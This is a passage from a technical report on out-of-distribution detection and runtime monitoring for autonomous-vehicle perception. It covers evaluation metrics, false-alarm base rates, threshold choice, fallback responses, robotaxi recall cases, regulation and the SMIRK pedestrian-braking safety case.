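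- **An "other" class.** A network that had trained on cups and skyscrapers as "other" recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice.
- **Training for uncertainty on unfamiliar images.** This improved the detection of most new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions.
- **Modelling the probability of the input.** Better models of familiar images sometimes made worse detectors, because the probability of an image under familiar conditions does not determine how probable it is under unfamiliar ones.

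Mu and colleagues avoid the loss of accuracy by freezing LARAD's original segmentation network and training only an added branch on unusual scenes, so the ordinary segmentation stays the same. The problem is also narrower on roads, because an obstacle detector only has to recognise things that occupy the road, not everything unlike a street scene. The high benchmark scores suggest that this is much easier. Garov and Chaudhuri similarly suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have helpful properties that the worst cases lack. But Li and colleagues name autonomous driving as a field where the unknown inputs are different each time, and the benchmarks contain only unknowns that somebody has already photographed or created.

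A score can also be useful even when it doesn't measure how unfamiliar an input is. A low softmax probability for someone pushing a bicycle counts as an error in out-of-distribution detection, but it is still a good reason for the car to slow down. For changes such as light fog, Li and colleagues suggest that making the network work in those conditions may be better than flagging them.

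## Testing a detector and setting its threshold

Developers must choose a threshold to turn a detector's score into an alarm. To test the detector at that threshold, they need images they have already sorted into inliers (familiar) and outliers (unfamiliar).

### Choosing the inliers and outliers

The inliers usually come from the test split of the network's own data set, and the outliers from elsewhere. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the Cityscapes validation images as inliers. Two of its outlier sets differ from the inliers mainly in the objects shown. One is Lost and Found, and the other is a set of Cityscapes photographs to which a generative model has added new objects.

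There is no natural point at which an image becomes unfamiliar. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened ordinary photographs by three increasing amounts, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. If testers count the least brightened images as unfamiliar, a detector that accepts them scores badly, even though the classifier labels about four in five of them correctly.

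### Two meanings of "FPR95"

Suppose a detector scores 80% of the outliers as stranger than any inlier, while the other 20% have the same score distribution as the inliers. The AUROC is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. A threshold that catches 95% of the outliers must catch three-quarters of the difficult ones, so it also flags three-quarters of the inliers. This 75% false-alarm rate at 95% detection makes the detector useless in a car, despite its good AUROC.

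In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) call this false-alarm rate FPR95. Keser and colleagues use the same name for the share of outliers that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of the inliers pass. For the detector above, that share is 0.95 × 20% = 19%. Anyone comparing detectors across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

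### Same accuracy, different detector

Henriksson and colleagues also tested how much a detector depends on the network it monitors. They trained four classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for 200 passes through the data. They saved each network after every tenth pass, along with its most accurate version, and tried three detectors on every version:

- The first used the maximum softmax probability.
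- ODIN makes a small change to the image that affects the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones.
- OpenMax adds an "unknown" class to the network's output.

Each of the three outlier sets had 10,000 images. The table shows ODIN's false-alarm rate at 95% detection for the most accurate version of each network.

| Network | Other photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | House numbers | Random noise |
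|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 55.8% | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| VGG16 | 61.0% | 45.4% | 99.8% |
| WRN-28 | 48.1% | 41.6% | 0.5% |
| WRN-40 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 26.7% |

With WRN-28, the detector was nearly perfect on noise and poor on house numbers. With VGG16, it failed completely on noise, because the noise activated that network more strongly than the training images did. Tiny ImageNet was hard for every network, partly because it shares some classes with CIFAR-10.

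More accurate networks generally had better detectors on Tiny ImageNet. But among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, AUROC varied by as much as 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 20% on house numbers. Poor tuning can't fully explain this, since the softmax detector varied too and has nothing to tune. Nothing in the training results indicated which versions would have good detectors.

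These networks are old and the images are tiny, so the effect may be smaller or larger on a modern road-scene network. The effect is still a good reason to retest the detector whenever developers retrain the network, even if accuracy stays the same.

### 1,800 alarms an hour

A detector that catches 95% of outliers with a false-alarm rate of 5% would do well in most of these tests. On the road, however, outliers are rare. If 1 frame in 10,000 is out-of-distribution, the share of alarms that are real is

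(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0019

or about 0.19%. At 10 frames a second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour. The detector raises about 1,800 alarms, of which three or four are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

In a test set with equal numbers of inliers and outliers, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. AUROC and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the ratio of inliers to outliers, but any measure based on precision (the share of alarms that are real) does. On Indian streets, U3HS's average uncertainty had an AUROC of 9.5%, but Schmidt and colleagues calculated an area under the precision-recall curve of 73.8%, presumably because the test contained many more Indian images than German ones.

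### Combining frames

The car could wait until the detector has flagged at least four of five consecutive frames. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of a false alarm in a block of five familiar frames would be

5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003

There are 7,200 such blocks in an hour, so the car would have one false alarm every four or five hours instead of 1,800 an hour. The chance of catching an unknown object that stays in view for the whole block would also rise, from 95% to 97.7%. But this would delay detection by up to half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

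But the errors are not independent. A strange shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause one in the next. Suppose 1% of the blocks contain something that triggers the detector in every frame, and the remaining false alarms are random, with the overall rate per frame still 5%. The four-of-five rule then leaves 72 false alarms an hour, nearly all from the persistent causes. Waiting for more frames helps only if the wait is longer than the cause lasts. Misses can persist too. If the 5% of objects that the detector misses are grey boxes on grey asphalt, it may miss them in every frame, and the detection rate stays at 95%.

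Henriksson writes that earlier frames carry significant information, but scored every image separately for lack of suitable public data sets. A team therefore has to measure on video how much combining frames improves detection.

### Remaining error against acceptance rate

A team can also test a detector by the errors it removes. For each threshold, the team calculates the acceptance rate, which is the share of inputs or pixels that the detector lets through, and the error rate among them. The results form a risk-coverage curve, where "coverage" means the acceptance rate, not how well a data set covers the input domain.

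For example, suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and the detector rejects 200 images, including 60 of those 100. The acceptance rate is 80% and the remaining error is 40/800 = 5%. Rejecting 200 images at random would have left the error at about 10%, so the detector has halved it.

Henriksson and colleagues calculated such curves for three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes driving data: PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab, one built on MobileNet and one on ResNet. They computed a Mahalanobis distance for each pixel from the network's outputs, using correctly classified training pixels as the reference, and rejected the pixels with the largest distances. As an example safety requirement, they set a maximum error of 15%, where error is 100% minus the segmentation score, with at least half the pixels accepted. The table shows the error before any rejection and the share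 of pixels accepted once the error is down to 15%.

| Test images | PSPNet: error | PSPNet: accepted | MobileNet: error | MobileNet: accepted | ResNet: error | ResNet: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new German cities | 18% | 99.2% | 20% | 98.2% | 19% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 27% | 86.2% | 29% | 46.4% | 25% | 93.5% |
| A2D2, southern Germany | 41% | 0.3% | 47% | 0.01% | 31% | 42.7% |
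| BDD100K, United States | 53% | 0.08% | 52% | 0.06% | 43% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 55% | 0.2% | 58% | 0.01% | 43% | 0.07% |

In Karlsruhe, the ResNet version reduced its error by 10 percentage points by rejecting 6.5% of the pixels. In the United States, PSPNet would have had to reject all but about 740 pixels of each image. Even the best network had an error of 29% on BDD100K with half the pixels rejected. Rejection therefore worked well, with few pixels lost, where the network was already fairly good, but it could not make up for poor performance elsewhere.

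The trade-off would be worse in a car, because Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold separately for each image, which a car can't do. On several data sets, stricter thresholds increased PSPNet's error because the detector discarded correct pixels before wrong ones. However, some errors may come from differences in labelling. For instance, A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes.

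Newer detectors can use features from large pretrained vision models. Keser and colleagues compared four such models, including CLIP and DINOv2, with seven established detection methods and found that the pretrained features identified outliers better. As they filtered out more of the flagged images, segmentation improved notably on the remaining ones, even though the detector had no access to the segmentation network.

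A recent aviation experiment is less encouraging. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a small network that finds runways in images. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the ODD. The second checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges are within the usual range of the training data. The third compares values from the network's last layer with those from correct detections in training. The test used 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

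| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected (share of all images) | Correct outputs rejected (share of all images) | Acceptance rate | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Last-layer values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The image-property monitor on its own was hardly better than chance. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, and conclude that monitors like these still reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

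### Should a detector find new inputs or wrong outputs?

Guérin and colleagues argue that developers should judge a monitor by the network errors it catches, because its purpose is to prevent those errors. Recognising new data is only a proxy for this. To test how good a proxy it is, they combined 27 outlier sets with two network designs to get 54 scenarios. They then used the known answers to simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which rejected every outlier and accepted every inlier.

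In most of the scenarios with new classes, this perfect novelty detector let through more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also makes mistakes on familiar images. When the outliers were altered images, such as blurred or brightened ones, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. Six real monitors ranked differently on novelty detection than on error detection, so a team that picks the best novelty detector may not get the best error detector.

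Their criterion is also easier to apply, because it requires only checking an output against its label, not deciding whether a slightly brightened photograph is "new", which has no clear answer. A simple way to improve the monitor under this criterion is to fit it only on the training images that the network gets right. For one simple monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% without noticeably reducing precision.

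The case for detecting novelty is that one correct output is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Suppose a network with no fog in its training or test data finds the pedestrian in a foggy frame. By Guérin and colleagues' criterion, an alarm for that frame is false. But a network that misses half of all pedestrians in fog would also have an even chance of finding this one, and the team has no test results to rule out such a failure rate. The alarm is a reasonable precaution until the team has tested the network in fog and found it reliable, after which it is just a nuisance.

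Dario and colleagues found another reason to check the input separately. When they added heavy noise to the runway images, the network was wrong on 81.6% of them. The last-layer monitor rejected 46% of the correct outputs but only 6% of the wrong ones, so the error rate among accepted images rose to 88.6%. The noise had disturbed the values that the monitor relied on. The image-property monitor, which does not use the network, rejected every image. However, it also rejected 94% of the correct outputs in heavy fog, a milder case.

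Novelty and error can also rise together, as they did across the three levels of fog in Schmidt and colleagues' tests.

It seems best to judge a detector by the errors it catches where the team has labelled tests, and by whether it flags novel inputs where the team has none and so cannot count errors.

### Setting the threshold

AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a high value suggests that a good threshold exists but doesn't show where it is. Dang, Delmas and colleagues investigated which data to use for choosing the threshold in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024). They tested 24 combinations of data set, network and detector against nine threats, including new classes, blur and adversarial attacks. Like Guérin and colleagues, they counted a rejection as correct if the network's output was wrong.

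The best thresholds came from combining familiar images with examples of the threat used in the test. Developers can't have such examples for an unforeseen threat, so Dang and colleagues tried replacing them with examples of the other eight threats. Overall, this worked no better than using familiar images alone, and it was worse on one of the two main measures. The other threats spread the scores so widely that the threshold was misplaced.

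The choice of target matters as well. Dang and colleagues first maximised the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of errors caught. In 116 of 864 experiments, this led to a threshold that rejected everything. For unknown threats they recommend the geometric mean of two shares, the wrong outputs rejected and the correct outputs accepted:

g = √(wrong outputs rejected × correct outputs accepted)

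The score g is the geometric mean of the fraction of errors a detector catches and the fraction of correct outputs it accepts, so a detector that rejects everything gets √(1 × 0) = 0. But g does not account for how rare errors are. A threshold that catches 95% of errors with 5% false alarms has g = 0.95, while one that catches 80% with 0.1% false alarms has g = 0.89. When errors are rare, at 10 frames a second, the first produces about 1,800 false alarms an hour and the second about 36.

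For a car, it makes more sense to start from how many false alarms passengers and other traffic can tolerate. One false alarm an hour is 1 in 36,000 frames. By the 3/n rule, showing that a detector stays below this rate takes about 108,000 independent familiar frames without a false alarm. These frames have to come from many separate drives. The team can then measure how many outliers the detector catches at the threshold that meets this rate. If it catches too few, the team needs a better detector, because moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms.

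### Testing against the unknown

The detector is meant to catch inputs that nobody foresaw, but the team can test it only on outliers that someone thought to include. A detector that finds mattresses and canoes may still miss a fallen street sign. The team cannot show that the test outliers represent the unknown ones, because that would require a sample of unknown outliers, and any outlier the team collects is no longer unknown. Dang and colleagues' results suggest that this problem also arises in practice, since tuning on eight threats did not prepare the detectors for a ninth.

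One partial remedy is to hold out a class. The team removes every motorcycle from the training data, trains the network and detector without them, and tests whether the detector flags motorcycles. Repeating this for each class gives a range of results instead of a single figure. But the held-out classes are still things that somebody thought to label, and they are probably more ordinary than what the car will fail on. The team is also testing different networks from the one in the car, which matters if small changes in a network can shift AUROC by 10% or more.

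Driving in a new city produces unfamiliar inputs that nobody hand-picked. Cityscapes has different cities in its training and validation sets, and the three networks' segmentation scores dropped only about four points from training to validation. BDD100K was a much harder test, but it differs from Cityscapes in country, cameras and camera angles. To isolate the effect of a new city, a team should record data there with its own sensors.

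Field recordings are the closest substitute for inputs that the team did not anticipate. The team fixes the detector and its threshold, then records what its cars encounter. Reviewing the flagged frames shows how many alarms were correct, but to find the misses, people also have to review frames that the detector accepted. If 1 frame in 10,000 is out-of-distribution, a random sample needs about a million frames to include 100 such frames. The team can search more efficiently by reviewing moments when the driver braked unexpectedly or the lidar detected something that the camera network did not, but this overrepresents misses that leave such traces. Once the team has adjusted the threshold using a batch of recordings, it needs new ones to test the result.

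## What the vehicle does with a flagged input

An alarm makes a car safer only if a safer action exists and there is time to take it. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If so, a better detector would not have prevented the collision. The car would have had to pass the SUV more slowly, even before the child was visible.

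### Six responses

The car can keep the detection and ignore the label, treating the object as an obstacle of unknown type. It then needs a way to locate the object without the classifier, and room to stop or steer around it. It will also treat a drifting plastic bag the same way as a rock. This approach doesn't cover hazards that aren't obstacles, such as an empty lane that workers have closed with cones.

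Relying on another sensor helps if that sensor works in the same conditions and tends to fail at different times. Developers also have to decide what the car does when the two disagree. In the earlier example, camera and lidar each missed 1% of pedestrians independently. If either sensor can trigger braking alone, the car misses only 0.01% of pedestrians, but it brakes for the false alarms of both. If both have to agree, most false alarms disappear, but the car misses 1.99%, about twice as many as with one sensor.

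Slowing down requires some distance ahead and an attentive driver behind. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, and a brief unnecessary slowdown does little harm, so the car can slow down on weak evidence. Slowing down is the wrong response to something the car should not enter at any speed, such as deep water.

A handover requires a person in the driving seat who is fit to drive and has time to understand the situation. The common Level 2 systems require the driver to watch the road constantly, and according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety release *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this monotony can lead to attention fatigue. The rare Level 3 systems require the driver to respond only when asked. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, normally gives that driver at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop by itself.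 At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in that time. A handover can therefore work for a foreseeable event, such as the end of a motorway, but not for a sudden one, such as a mattress appearing in the lane.

A remote operator can help once the car is stationary or has plenty of time. This requires a working data link and enough staff. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, an average of 25 operators are busy at any moment. With the 1,800 false alarms per car per hour calculated earlier, that number would rise to 45,000.

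Remote assistants also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

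The car can also stop, which requires a place where it will not endanger others and a way to decide when to start moving again.

### Programmed safeguards around the network

Developers can build some of these responses into the software's architecture. Salay and Czarnecki describe several patterns for doing so.

In a safety envelope, a conventionally programmed component runs continuously alongside the network and handles all safety-critical duties. The network improves the driving within the limits that this component sets. For example, the programmed component keeps the car from hitting any object, while the network's pedestrian labels help the planner choose a comfortable speed. The envelope needs no alarm because it does not depend on the network's confidence.

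The pattern works only if engineers can replace the safety requirement with a stricter one that they can specify completely, such as "do not hit objects" instead of "do not hit pedestrians". Salay and Czarnecki say it aims for a guaranteed zero error rate. That seems too optimistic for a real car, since the sensors can still miss an object, and a car that follows "do not hit objects" could still enter an empty closed lane.

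The eight-foot rule for pedestrians, described earlier, is an example of a simplex architecture, in which a cruder but verifiably safe classifier takes over when the network's confidence drops. An out-of-distribution detector could also trigger this fallback, to cover errors the network makes with high confidence, such as giving a mattress a 99% "pedestrian" score.

A third pattern uses a monitor that checks inputs and outputs against whatever partial specification exists. If the monitor finds a violation, it disables the function and puts the system into a safe state. This pattern assumes that a safe state is within reach, but switching the function off in the fast lane at 110 km/h does not provide one.

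### A time budget for one obstacle

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when its detector first flags an object 30 metres ahead. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v (t_detect + t_confirm + t_brake) + v² / 2a

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. The times below are assumptions. The detector takes 0.1 seconds to process a frame, the four-of-five rule takes up to 0.5 seconds to confirm the alarm, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up pressure. The deceleration is 7 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one.

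| Situation | Before full braking | Under full braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 11.1 m | 13.8 m | 24.9 m |
| Wet road | 11.1 m | 24.1 m | 35.2 m |
| Wet road, no confirmation | 4.2 m | 24.1 m | 28.3 m |
| Wet road, braking at 3 m/s² during confirmation | 10.7 m | 19.2 m | 29.9 m |

On the wet road, the car hits the object at about 23 km/h. If it didn't wait for confirmation, it would stop in time, but it would also brake hard for every single-frame false alarm. In the compromise shown in the last row, the car brakes moderately at the first flag and fully once the alarm is confirmed, and it stops just short of the object. If the alarm is false, the car loses about 5 km/h.

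At 110 km/h, the car needs 91 metres to stop, even on a dry road. With only 30 metres available, it would travel 24 metres before the brakes took hold, and it would hit the object at about 105 km/h. No choice of fallback helps in this case, so the detector has to work at a longer range or the car has to drive more slowly.

Brake tests leave out part of this budget. NHTSA has proposed measuring the stopping distance of cars without manual controls from the moment the software transmits the braking command, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). That measurement would exclude the 8.3 metres the car in this example travels before the command is sent.

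### When stopping does harm

Suppose a false alarm makes the car brake at 7 m/s² for a shadow while another car is following one second behind at the same speed. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at about 35 km/h.

Crash data don't show how often this happens. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 and found that the Waymo car was stationary in 28 of 64 Waymo crashes in driverless operation. They did not establish whether it had a good reason to be stopped. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven ones, but the confidence interval runs from 65% less to 3% more often.

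A stationary car can also be in the way. In July 2026 the top US vehicle safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders (Reuters, *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, 2026). California now requires companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and lets officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). The problem is worse when one cause stops many cars at once, as a power outage in San Francisco did to Waymo's cars.

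Driving off again after a stop has its own risks. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software because a stopped car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and resume driving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025).

### What the recall reports show

Companies must report safety defects to NHTSA, and a robotaxi recall usually means a software update. Recent reports describe several conditions that driverless cars handled badly. They do not state whether any out-of-distribution detector raised an alarm, but they often show whether the car had recognised the condition.

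| Condition | What the car did | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April 2026 (Waymo) | Detected the water, slowed and drove on | Yes, but mishandled |
| Stopped school bus, autumn 2025 (Waymo) | Stopped or slowed, then set off too early | Yes, but mishandled |
| Closed freeway ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 (Waymo) | Drove past the closure signs | No |
| Closed freeway lanes near San Francisco, May 2026 (Waymo) | Drove between the cones | Unclear |
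| Smoke at a fire, June 2026 (Zoox) | Entered the scene, then braked hard and stopped | Unclear |

An unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car had detected potentially untraversable water and "proceeded at reduced speed". The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the ODD without requiring the cars to recognise anything new. Waymo was still working on the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. About two weeks later, it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with flooded areas, according to SFist (2026).

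The school-bus defect came from a conflict between two rules. Waymo's cars are supposed to wait for a bus with flashing lights and to avoid blocking buses. While a car waited, the software sometimes treated it as an obstruction and moved it, as Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo reported no collisions from this behaviour.

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp closures in six events, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so it is unclear how much perception contributed.

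In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", but left the cause field blank. According to the report, an unoccupied Zoox car entered a fire scene with no cones around it, braked hard while trying to steer away, and later reversed under remote guidance. The hard braking suggests that the car detected a hazard late, though not necessarily the smoke. Zoox found no similar events and updated all 105 vehicles.

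Better detection of unfamiliar inputs might have helped in Phoenix, and possibly with the smoke and the cones near San Francisco. It probably would have helped little with the flood or the school buses, because in those cases the car already had the information it needed but took the wrong action.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Teoh and colleagues compared the crash rate of Waymo's cars in driverless operation with that of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read each incident description and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that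 figure is based on two Waymo crashes.

The judgements were subjective, and Waymo's cars may have driven on easier roads. Nearly half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Still, the overall gap is large, and earlier studies with other methods also found lower rates.

There is too little data to compare deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles, but human drivers would average only about one over that distance. By the 3/n rule, Waymo's record rules out only fatal crash rates above 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

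The study provides little evidence about the conditions in the recalls. Its data end in December 2024, before any of the events in the table, and it excludes the roads where the construction-zone events happened. It measures crashes, so it does not count illegally passing a school bus unless the car hits something. A fleet can therefore crash less often than people do and still repeatedly mishandle one rare condition. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than that of human drivers does not make a deployment "safe", since the human average includes impaired and distracted drivers.

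### From the road back to the data

Salay and Czarnecki describe one way of learning from such events, which they call data harvesting. The car saves inputs on which the classifier has low confidence, and engineers analyse them later to improve the data set. They add that a common measure of confidence, the distance from the decision boundary, becomes less reliable for rarer inputs. A team that saves only low-confidence inputs would therefore miss some of the most useful ones. It should also save inputs from hard braking and from questions to remote operators, along with a random sample of ordinary driving. Outsiders can also help, as in Austin, where cameras on the school buses recorded Waymo's violations.

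What the team does with a recording depends on what went wrong:

- If the alarm was false, the recording joins the familiar images for setting the detector's threshold.
- If the scene shows a condition missing from the list, the team adds the condition and has new cells to fill.
- If no label fits the object, the label list may need a new class.
- If perception was correct, as it apparently was at the flooded road, the case belongs in the tests of the planning software. More pictures of water would not change the car's decision.

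The team should keep some recordings of each new condition out of training, preferably from different places. Otherwise it can't tell, for example, whether the network has learned to recognise construction zones in general or only the ones where it failed.

A fix also needs verification, because it changes software that other behaviour depends on. Waymo's cars already had the feature for not blocking buses before August 2025, but the defect appeared only when a new release changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. The construction-zone update raised the priority of construction zones relative to other freeway hazards, so its tests have to include those hazards too, in case the cars now avoid them less well.

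A team also cannot assume that the fix corrects the original fault. Waymo finished installing its school-bus update on 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The later incidents may have had different causes. In the January incident in Austin, for example, the car waited as intended until the assistant gave it the wrong answer.

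Something similar happened with freeway construction zones. Waymo updated its cars in June 2026. On 5 November, three of them entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and that Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market.

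Rare failures are easy to miss in a short test. If a car still fails in one of every 1,000 encounters with a school bus, it has a 74% chance of passing 300 in a row. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. Waymo's fleet meets thousands of school buses a week, so it could collect that evidence quickly, but any remaining fault would put the children at those stops at risk. Testing should therefore start with simulation and replayed recordings.

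### Rules for leaving the operational design domain

The United States has no federal performance standard for what an automated car must do at the edge of its ODD. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rule, for which the agency would begin by asking the public how to assess automated driving. NHTSA expects to define "behavioral competencies" with objective, repeatable tests, which would also address the areas where the system is the sole driver. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that the agency's head wants to finalise the requirements before President Trump's current term ends. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE consortium to develop the standard.

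*NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that in June NHTSA withdrew a plan for a voluntary programme covering companies that build or operate automated vehicles. The agency's more immediate proposals concern hardware, such as the lighting rules it proposed in October, which include optional cyan lamps to identify automated cars. For now, US authorities mostly act after something has gone wrong. California's freeway ban, for instance, will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work, according to the DMV in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

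UN Regulation No. 157 requires a lane-keeping system to recognise the limits of its operational design domain and prompt the driver to take over. If the system will foreseeably leave that domain, for example at the end of a motorway, the prompt must come early enough for the car to stop first if the driver doesn't respond. In that case the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally slowing at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, waiting 10 seconds for a response and then braking at that rate takes about 524 metres. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, had set June 2026 as its target for adopting a broader regulation on automated driving systems.

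EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, which may have no driver to take over. As adopted in 2022, it requires the system to detect when it reaches the limits of its ODD and to bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", typically a stop.

Both sets of rules depend on the car detecting that it is leaving its ODD. A car that mistakes a closed ramp for an open one, as Waymo's did in Phoenix, has no trigger to start the manoeuvre.

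## A worked safety case for a pedestrian braking system

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Salay and Czarnecki describe it as a traceable path from each hazard, through safety goals and requirements, to the test results. It must also include an argument that the lists of hazards and requirements are adequately complete.

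Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The diagram starts with a claim, called a goal, and a strategy box explains how smaller claims support it. Each branch ends in evidence, such as a test report, and side boxes hold context and assumptions. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, give the example of an automated truck that must not cause unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Their starting template has two claims, that the truck classifies road and weather correctly and that it recognises when it is outside the ODD. A truck could satisfy both claims when it detects heavy snow and still drive on, so they add a claim that it then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

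### SMIRK's hazards and requirements

Complete safety cases are rarely public. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system they built for a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages, from scoping to deployment, and provides GSN templates and a list of 34 documents to produce.

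SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural single-lane road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, the software sends the camera image to YOLOv5, an object detector. If YOLOv5 detects a pedestrian, an autoencoder checks whether the object looks like the training data, and a few programmed rules check that it is physically plausible. The car brakes fully only if every check passes. An out-of-distribution alarm therefore prevents the braking and leaves the driver in control.

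A hazard workshop identified two dangers. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may die, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, the result can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract the braking. The top requirement covers both dangers: SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into a requirement to identify pedestrians and another to reject input unlike the training data. They then set numerical limits, which the table compares with the results on the verification data.

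| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm and process 10 images a second, and it met both limits easily.

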